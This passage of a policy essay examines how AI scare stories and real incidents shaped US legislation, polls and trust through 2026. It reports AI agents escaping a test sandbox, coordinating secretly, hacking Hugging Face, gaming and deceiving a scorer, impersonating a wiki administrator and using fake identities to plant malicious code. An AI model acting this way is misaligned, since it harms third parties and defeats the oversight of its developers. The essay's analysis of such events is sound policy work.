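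Quick corrections explain part of the silence. Corrections of the four stories took between one day and about nine, less time than Congress usually needs to arrange a hearing. An aide who suggested a hearing on the drone story in early June 2023 would have learned of Hamilton's withdrawal before finding a witness.

The stories also came without a proposal for a law. Nobody seems to have had a bill ready on encrypted channels between bots, and it is hard to think what a bill against the runaway robot would have required. Lawmakers had more to work with after a real incident. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and by 1 October there had been a Senate hearing (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026) and a bill on liability (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers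 say*, 2026).

These four examples don't show that Congress can tell true stories from false ones, because most true stories about AI don't lead to hearings either. To find out whether the corrections mattered, a researcher would have to compare false stories with true ones that were equally frightening and popular, and four examples are far too few for that. The Gatwick drones are another reason for caution, since ministers acted while the sightings were still unconfirmed. Hamilton's story might have had more effect if it had remained unresolved for months.

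### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's order

Joe Biden watched a fictional film about a rogue AI while preparing the executive order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. He saw *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one evening at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. In the film's opening minutes, the AI, called the Entity, sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Boak and O'Brien reported in *Biden signing new AI order* (2023) that, according to Reed, if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

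Biden was already concerned about AI when the film opened in American cinemas in July 2023. In June he had met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers took up the subject at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could imitate a person's voice from three seconds of recording. He also believed the government had reacted too late to social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. Labour and civil rights groups were meanwhile pressing the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing.

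Most of the order can be explained without the film. Biden told the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien trace this to his worry about false images and sounds. He also used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. That requirement is closer to the film's subject, but the order built on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from the companies earlier that year.

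After watching *WarGames*, Reagan asked his generals a question, and their answer led to a directive. Boak and O'Brien report nothing similar about Biden. The film that Reed recalled Biden watching may have added some urgency to work that was already well under way. They do not mention Hamilton's drone story, even though it supposedly described a real test by Biden's own air force.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, so it lasted less than 15 months. Republicans had promised to do this in their 2024 platform because they thought the order held back innovation. They would have had the same objection if Biden had not watched the film.

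### What alarming headlines do to opinion

Gebru and Bender's complaint about superintelligence repeats an old argument that people who hear too much about extinction will stop caring about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Many scare stories are about machines that rebel, so if the argument is right, a false story would do harm even if no law followed from it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about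 benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines. Running many tests makes chance findings likely, so an asterisk marks the results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
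|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Five frightening headlines raised concern about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about anything else. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third study. In the first study, the headlines also made people a little more worried about immediate harm.

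Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Frightening headlines changed their views slightly but did not reverse that order. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* after testing messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when messages deal with nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They work in advocacy and communications, so they know the practical problem well but also run campaigns of their own.

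These results are reassuring mainly about individuals, who can worry about two things at once. Committees have limited time for hearings, and an afternoon that senators spend on rogue AI is not available for software that rejects job applicants unfairly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, similarly accepts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

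Hoes and Gilardi also did not tell participants that a headline was false and then measure how much worry remained. Research on continued influence suggests that some would remain, but it is likely to be small because the initial effect was a quarter of a point. However, the effect may be different for someone who hears about rogue AI every week for a year than for someone who reads five headlines in an online survey.

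Concern about AI is also not quite the same as support for rules. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI governance in their second study, but their article focuses on how people judged the risks. In an earlier experiment, Heinrich and Witko (2024) found that describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it among people who knew more about technology, according to Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*.

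### Whether support for rules follows the stories

Polls show that a majority supported AI rules before most of the false stories spread. If those stories were driving public opinion, support should jump when one spreads and perhaps fall back after the correction. Bullock and colleagues found broad support for regulation among Americans in a nationally representative survey from 2023. Rice reported in *Americans say 'too little' AI regulations* (2026) that many Americans still thought there was too little regulation in June 2026, before the summer's incidents.

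The most useful recent poll series comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up from 60% in December 2025. Only 12% wanted less. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, as national polls often do, chance alone could produce a difference of roughly four points, so the rise is probably real. But two polls ten months apart can't show whether opinion rose gradually or jumped in a single week.

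Navigator Research asked about priorities more often. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, so most of the rise came in the last two months.

Moltbook falls in the slow period. Even if it had caused the entire increase between December and August, which is very unlikely, the effect would have been four points. The robot videos fall in the fast period, but so do the report about the Chinese ship, the Senate hearing and the midterm election campaign. On 15 September, two days after the robot caption appeared, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described senators from both parties pressing for a vote on an AI bill. Monthly polls cannot separate the effect of the robot videos from the effects of other events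 in the same few weeks.

The change in Americans' priorities may matter more for legislation than the change in their support for regulation. Most already wanted more regulation in 2025, but hardly any of them listed AI among their main concerns, so politicians could ignore them with little risk. Ignoring them had become somewhat riskier by October 2026, when AI ranked about level with crime and taxes, though still far behind the cost of living, which 61% chose.

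Comparing different polls can create a trend where none exists. In mid-September, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). In a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, the figure was 64% (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The difference doesn't show that the robot videos frightened the country, because one poll covered voters and the other all adults, and pollsters often get different answers when they offer different choices. The 74% of voters who wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, in a poll covered by MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), were answering a different question.

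Polls also rarely measure the particular fear that these stories exploit. When Navigator Research asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security. That option combined scams and cyberattacks with AI threatening humanity, so the result does not show how many people were worried about AI threatening humanity.

### Wanting rules without trusting the people who warn

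A false story could damage trust in the person who told it without changing support for regulation. Polls suggest that many Americans already support regulating AI while distrusting politicians or technology companies. In Labow's figures, 39% trust neither party to handle AI well and only 31% approve of President Trump's handling of it, yet about eight in ten think the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) found that most people wanted more regulation and that distrust of large technology companies crossed party lines.

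Distrust of a company can lead to opposite conclusions about its warnings. In September 2026 some Republicans in Congress dismissed AI companies' talk of catastrophe as an attempt to make money, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). They distrusted the companies but seemed fairly relaxed about the technology, so warnings they found suspicious made them worry even less. Many of their voters evidently see it differently, since 61% of Republicans told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation. People who think a company would lie to make money may also think it should be supervised.

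Bullock and colleagues measured these kinds of trust separately. In their 2023 survey, people who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more likely to. Those who saw greater risks also wanted more regulation, including bans on some systems. The survey cannot show which attitude came first. For example, someone who already wants strict rules may come to distrust the companies that resist them.

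If trust does affect support for regulation, the effect of a false story depends on who told it. When a company exaggerates its product's abilities and has to retract the claim, people may trust the company less and want more supervision. When a colonel describes a test that never happened, people may instead doubt the government's ability to supervise AI. Hamilton's correction probably had no measurable effect of this kind, since one officer's mistake is a small part of anyone's experience of government. A regulator that repeatedly had to withdraw its own warnings would risk losing more trust.

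When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts from outside government and the industry. A new federal agency came second with 33%, and AI companies got 21%. Another 17% trusted none of the options, although some of these people presumably want rules too.

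## The 2026 test: real incidents, disputed accounts and the charge of a hoax

The stories about Hamilton's drone and Facebook's chatbots led to no known bill. In July 2026 lawmakers had a real event to react to. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Both companies confirmed the break-in. People have since argued about how to describe it and what it implies about future AI systems.

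### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had got into its systems. Three days later a security alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation, and on 20 July staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible and called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident". The company had been measuring how well the models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models were not supposed to have open access to the internet.

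Since the victim reported the attack first, OpenAI could hardly have invented it. But the early coverage was unreliable. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said much more plainly that the company "had a significant security incident". Two days later, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) attributed the incident to a single agent.

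The real number was much larger. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

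The investigators also revised the account of the motive. OpenAI had first said the agents broke in to get the answers to their test. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They expected a check that OpenAI had not included. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the effort did not improve their scores.

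OpenAI admitted in the same post that it had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July other staff dealt with an outage that agents had caused, but the people leading the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating. They fixed what they had found, and the hacking tests resumed.

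Corrections had made the drone and chatbot stories less frightening. This event turned out to be bigger than first reported, and the later facts made OpenAI's handling of it look worse.

### Other incidents

Reports of similar incidents followed. By 14 August, the American broadcaster NPR had presented several of these incidents together as a sign that AI agents are unpredictable (Ruwitch, *Recent AI 'escapes' are a warning*, 2026).

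One came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a hacking test there, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to win approval for the code and sent messages to real people, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI said this incident, and another involving a company called Irregular, were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

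In early September, news broke that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki in the spring and used it to swap messages, some of them posing as its administrator. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months without disclosing it. That is a bad sign for trust, because outsiders can only judge the incidents they hear about.

### Civilizations of agents, or a broken fence

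In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) collected the most excited descriptions of the July incident. A widely cited blog post said the agents had started several "civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network described "a whole emergent AI society". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote that the agents "selected a leader, had kamikaze agents, and executed an attack".

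Higgins calls this hysteria. Yet each description is a stretched version of something that OpenAI or METR reported.

| Description | What OpenAI and METR reported |
|---|---|
| Several "civilizations", one of which took over part of OpenAI | Staff cleared the agents' message board in early July without knowing its importance, and agents rebuilt it. Agents later gained full control of one research cluster. |
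| "A whole emergent AI society" | Agents divided up work and shared discoveries, but also got in each other's way. |
| The agents "selected a leader" | One agent passed its notes to another, which sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. |
| "Kamikaze agents" | Some agents risked failing their own tests, or deliberately ended them, to gather information for the rest. |

These descriptions are exaggerated but not false. "Civilization" suggests something that lasts, but activity on the main message board peaked after three days and had dropped sharply two days later. The agent that coordinated a tenth of the work was important, but it was not elected. A "kamikaze" agent risked nothing worse than a failed test.

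Critics object that such language hides the people responsible. Techdirt argues that calling software "rogue" misleadingly treats it as a person. Higgins cites an analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that blamed human decisions for the breach, and he argues that OpenAI either permitted the access or built its restrictions badly.

OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company chose to run the test with reduced safeguards, overlooked the signs in May, and gave the agents tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198.

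But Higgins goes too far when he writes that the agents were coordinating as instructed. OpenAI and METR both report that these agents were supposed to work alone. Some of the agents also wrote, in the reasoning they produced before acting, that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but they carried on anyway.

The two explanations are compatible. If a dog gets through a broken fence and bites a neighbour, the owner should have mended the fence, but the bite is also evidence about how the dog behaves. A legislator who accepts both explanations can require better safeguards around AI systems and tests of the systems themselves, without deciding which explanation mattered more.

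The disagreement matters more for predictions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody can contain one like this. The question is fair, but OpenAI had not used its full safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence that they would have failed.

### What the investigators could and could not examine

METR and Redwood Research established how many agents took part in the attack over about a week, how they divided the work and why they joined. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they put a lot of effort into deceiving the automatic scorer. The rarity of that motive weakens the most sinister reading of the incident.

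The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out most of the earlier misbehaviour in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Three people spent six days at the company and had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyse much of it. METR warns that those agents were often unreliable.

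Their findings therefore support the claim that the agents did something new and worrying, but leave open how much OpenAI is to blame. The best evidence on that comes from OpenAI's admissions, which are believable because a company has little reason to exaggerate its mistakes. But they may be incomplete, as the story of the German wiki suggests.

### Bills within two days

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The act would require companies with the most powerful models to be able to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. A company that ignored the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That week, six House members from both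 parties proposed that developers of such models submit them to independent security audits.

Congress had been working on AI for some time. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) is dated 8 June. Four days earlier, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development, meaning that federal law would override them, and would require large developers to publish safety plans.

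Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, acted much like one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs. Shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, he had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. After the disclosure, he said the incident was "precisely why" the country needed secure testing with government agencies involved.

The government had also shown in June that it could act without a new law. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models after learning that researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

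### A resignation with 100 million views

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Within days his post had more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike wrote something very similar when he left OpenAI in May 2024 and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million views in two days.

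The argument was much the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. Lichtenberg thinks the public had become more receptive. In early 2026, polls began to find that most Americans opposed new data centres, partly because of electricity bills, and a warning about the industry now reached people who already disliked it. He also suggests an availability cascade. Neither explanation depends on whether Coxon was right. The Hugging Face reports, published two weeks earlier, may also have helped.

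Coxon also had unusual support from former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

Senators responded quickly. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was working on a bill to pause AI development. He arranged a closed briefing for colleagues with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

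Cruz was also negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. People close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive, but that probably overstates its role. Thune and Klobuchar had already got a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress, so the resignation seems to have revived an existing project.

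The new version was stricter than most earlier federal proposals. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published any text or agreed on who would run the safety tests.

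### "HOAX"

On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax in a series of posts. Stan's *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026) reports that he compared them to the Russia investigation, his two impeachments and warnings about climate change. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

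Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him. Johnson said that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could choose to slow down on their own, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. But not every Republican agreed. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Josh Hawley kept promoting his bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models.

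Congress had dozens of proposals across the two chambers, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, but it lacked agreement, and time before the November elections. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for legislation as "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch bill without a formal vote. The bill would leave companies in control of the switch, and Kennedy thought anything more ambitious was impossible before the elections.

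By 28 September the only AI measure Congress seemed at all likely to pass before November was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The next day Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the negotiators might not even introduce their bill before November.

Trump's posts may have contributed to this, since Republicans who voted for a safety bill would now be contradicting their president. But the talks might well have stalled anyway. Senators were already disagreeing about the tests before Trump posted anything. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said the calendar was too tight and other bills came first.

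### After the elections

In November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. On 19 November John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, complaining that the Senate "is acting too slowly" on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He wanted the next leader to have a plan for regulation on the first day, including outside evaluation of models and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and asked colleagues to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable.

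The next day, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) showed that the party was still pursuing the subject on 4 December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Moran and two Democrats were launching a House caucus on AI safety. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a joint congressional committee modelled on the one created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

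These plans are mostly about organisation. A committee can hold hearings and demand documents, but it can't stop a company from releasing a model. Using those powers would keep AI on the agenda after the public loses interest, which would answer part of Coffee's worry about what happens once a crisis has passed.

Trump can also veto any bill the new majority passes. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Hickenlooper expected the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators, as well as many Republicans in the House. Otherwise, they will need a bill Trump is willing to sign.

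### Do AI companies profit from fear?

Like Trump, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, asks why an industry would warn people about itself. It suspects AI companies of spreading fear for profit or to shape regulation. The fear could work as advertising, since calling a product dangerously powerful also tells customers that it is powerful. It could also work as lobbying. Large companies that expect regulation have a reason to help write it, and may prefer rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

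Higgins makes the advertising argument about Hugging Face and accuses journalists of repeating "ad copy". Republican congressman Thomas Massie makes the lobbying argument. Newsweek quotes him as saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them. He doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

Some of the evidence fits, since each company drew a lesson that suited its business. When OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company, it used the same post to invite security teams to apply for access to models with strong hacking abilities. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that AI safety needed openness and broad access, which is also how his company makes money. On lobbying, both the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the Senate bill would override state laws, which might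 be worth more to a company than the new federal duties would cost it.

But if the July disclosure was advertising, it also hurt OpenAI. The company admitted that it had lost control of its test and missed the signs. It delayed some of its most advanced training and accepted restrictions that slowed its research. Within two days, lawmakers were proposing penalties of millions of dollars a day.

Trump's version of the argument also has a gap. If strict rules would bankrupt the companies, their leaders can't be asking for those rules to make money. The request makes commercial sense if the leaders expect mild rules that help them against smaller rivals, but then the rules are no threat to the industry. He could reply that the leaders have misjudged what Congress would do with the power, but that would make their request a mistake rather than a hoax.

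The suspicion is least convincing when aimed at people who gave something up to issue a warning. Coxon, Leike and Sharma left their jobs at leading AI companies, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, but he said the company has no concrete plan for controlling its future products, which is unlikely to help sell them. METR, whose report alarmed many people, took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 to carry it out. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote in a personal capacity that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

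Coxon's personal sacrifice is good evidence that he believes his warning about extinction, but poor evidence that the warning is correct. His sincerity also doesn't clear Anthropic, the company he was criticising. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the government to support ways of deliberately slowing AI development. Some signatories had a lot of money at stake in how Congress responded and others had very little, so a single judgement about the industry's motives will be wrong about many of them.

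Motives are also poor evidence of whether a danger exists. Uniroyal had a financial interest in calling Alar safe, and NRDC had an interest in publicity, but neither interest showed what the chemical did to mice. A company might also exaggerate a real danger for profit. Motives are most useful for deciding which claims to check first.

### A hoax charge without a hoax

With Alar, the growers' allies could point to a real exaggeration, and it took years for "Alar" to become shorthand for a false alarm. Trump moved much faster. In the posts that Stan and Roll Call quote, he questioned motives and listed things his supporters already believed to be hoaxes. He did not cite Hamilton's drone, Moltbook or any other discredited story.

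His posts also attacked the prediction that AI would destroy humanity, not the report that it had broken into Hugging Face, which his own technology adviser was monitoring in July. Nobody can refute a prediction of extinction with a correction, or prove it to a person who calls it a hoax, because the date for checking it hasn't arrived. A true incident therefore gives only limited protection to the larger warnings that people base on it. Johnson could accept that the July attack was real and still say that talk of extinction was overstated.

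Because of the comparison with climate change, someone who already rejects climate warnings can reject AI warnings by analogy, without knowing what the agents did. Someone who accepts climate science may take it as a reason to worry. Thierer's argument against technology panics at least depends on evidence about past scares, whereas Trump's depends mainly on which side a person is already on.

False stories could still make the hoax charge more persuasive. Anyone who wants an example of hype can cite the descriptions of civilizations and kamikaze agents, and an undecided senator might find an exposed exaggeration more convincing than a list of Trump's grievances. But careful reporting would not have prevented the posts of 14 September. People who hope to keep AI policy from being called a hoax by avoiding every mistake are trying to meet a standard that their opponents don't apply.

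### Five months later

The incidents and Coxon's resignation clearly drew attention to AI. But Navigator Research's polls can't show how much of AI's rise as a public priority that autumn was due to Hugging Face, to Coxon, to electricity bills or to the election campaign.

The effect on bills is easier to see. Lawmakers introduced at least two within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and senators revived a third after Coxon resigned. But bills are easy to introduce, and any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, as the Toyota bill did.

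None of the federal safety bills had become law by early December, but judging by earlier scares, five months is too early to call that a failure. Congress passed its first computer crime law 16 months after *WarGames* opened, and Superfund 28 months after the first emergency declaration at Love Canal. It never passed the Toyota bill. Five months in, it would have been hard to tell which of the three would lead to a law.

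The effect on trust is the hardest to judge. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek reported in December, 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. At least 65% therefore held both views, so distrust of the people issuing many of the warnings had not turned most Americans against rules. One poll can't show whether that distrust grew after July or whether Trump's posts added to it.

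## How independent checking affects the credibility of AI warnings

Reporters who wanted to know whether a drone had attacked its operator had to ask the Air Force, which was embarrassed by the story. Fact-checkers had no stake in the answer, but they couldn't see the records. A convincing check needs someone who can see the evidence and has no stake in the result. With AI, the people who can see the evidence usually work for the company or military unit involved.

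The check also has to come soon enough to matter. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, and the outside investigators published their findings five weeks later. The delay did little harm because the break-in was real, but if the story had been false, the correction would have come more than a month after the bill.

### How aviation does it

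In the United States, an independent board has investigated aircraft accidents for decades. When an accident kills or seriously injures someone, or badly damages the aircraft, the operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately. The same applies to some serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The board investigates and publishes the probable cause, but it can't make rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does that, and its rules or inspections sometimes turn out to have contributed to a crash. In 1974 Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so that investigators could criticise the regulator freely.

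The board usually publishes the basic facts within about a month and takes a year or two to determine the cause. It relies on the manufacturer and the airline for technical help, because they know the aircraft best, but its own staff lead the investigation and write the analysis.

Accidents are rare, so a second system collects near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The FAA set up a reporting programme and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

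*CALLBACK*, the newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), describes reporting as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA analyses the reports and removes names from them. It now receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA received more than 100,000 reports in 2023 and issued 243 hazard alerts. That is about one alert for every 400 reports. Reports are also used in a database, newsletters and research studies, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

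NASA doesn't verify most of these reports. An analyst can phone the sender with questions before removing the name, but a determined liar could probably get an invented near miss into the database. The liar would gain little, though, because the report would bring them no publicity and one odd report among thousands is unlikely to change a rule.

It is harder to say whether the NTSB keeps false stories from shaping rules. The security measures that followed the rumours of terrorism over TWA flight 800 became law in 1996, while the Navy was still recovering wreckage. The board's final report, published in August 2000, found that vapour in a fuel tank had exploded, probably because of a short circuit. In 2008 the FAA ordered airlines to make fuel tanks less flammable.

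The investigation was far too slow to stop the first set of rules, but it led to a rule about the real hazard. Nobody would have looked for that hazard if investigators had concluded that a bomb caused the crash. One crash can't show how often lawmakers wait because an investigation is pending.

### What AI companies have to report

Anyone checking an AI story has much less to work with than someone checking an aviation story. The table compares aviation's arrangements with those for AI as they stood in December 2026. The details of the AI laws come mainly from a comparison by METR (2026).

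| Arrangement | What it covers | Who receives reports | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation accidents | Deaths, serious injuries, major damage, some serious incidents | NTSB | Immediately | Early facts, then a full report |
| US aviation near misses | Anything unsafe; reporting is voluntary | NASA | None | Reports without names |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No reports; lawmakers get a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
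| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same incidents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No reports; lawmakers get a yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No routine publication |
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Serious incidents | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Usually 15 days | No routine publication |
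| Public incident databases | Whatever the press or the public reports | The database's editors | None | Every entry |

In both states, a developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

SB 53's definition of an incident is narrow. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists four kinds:

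- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

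The first three categories require actual harm. According to the same analysis, legislators had narrowed some of the categories this way to satisfy the bill's opponents. As a result, the categories leave out most near misses, which NASA's system exists to collect.

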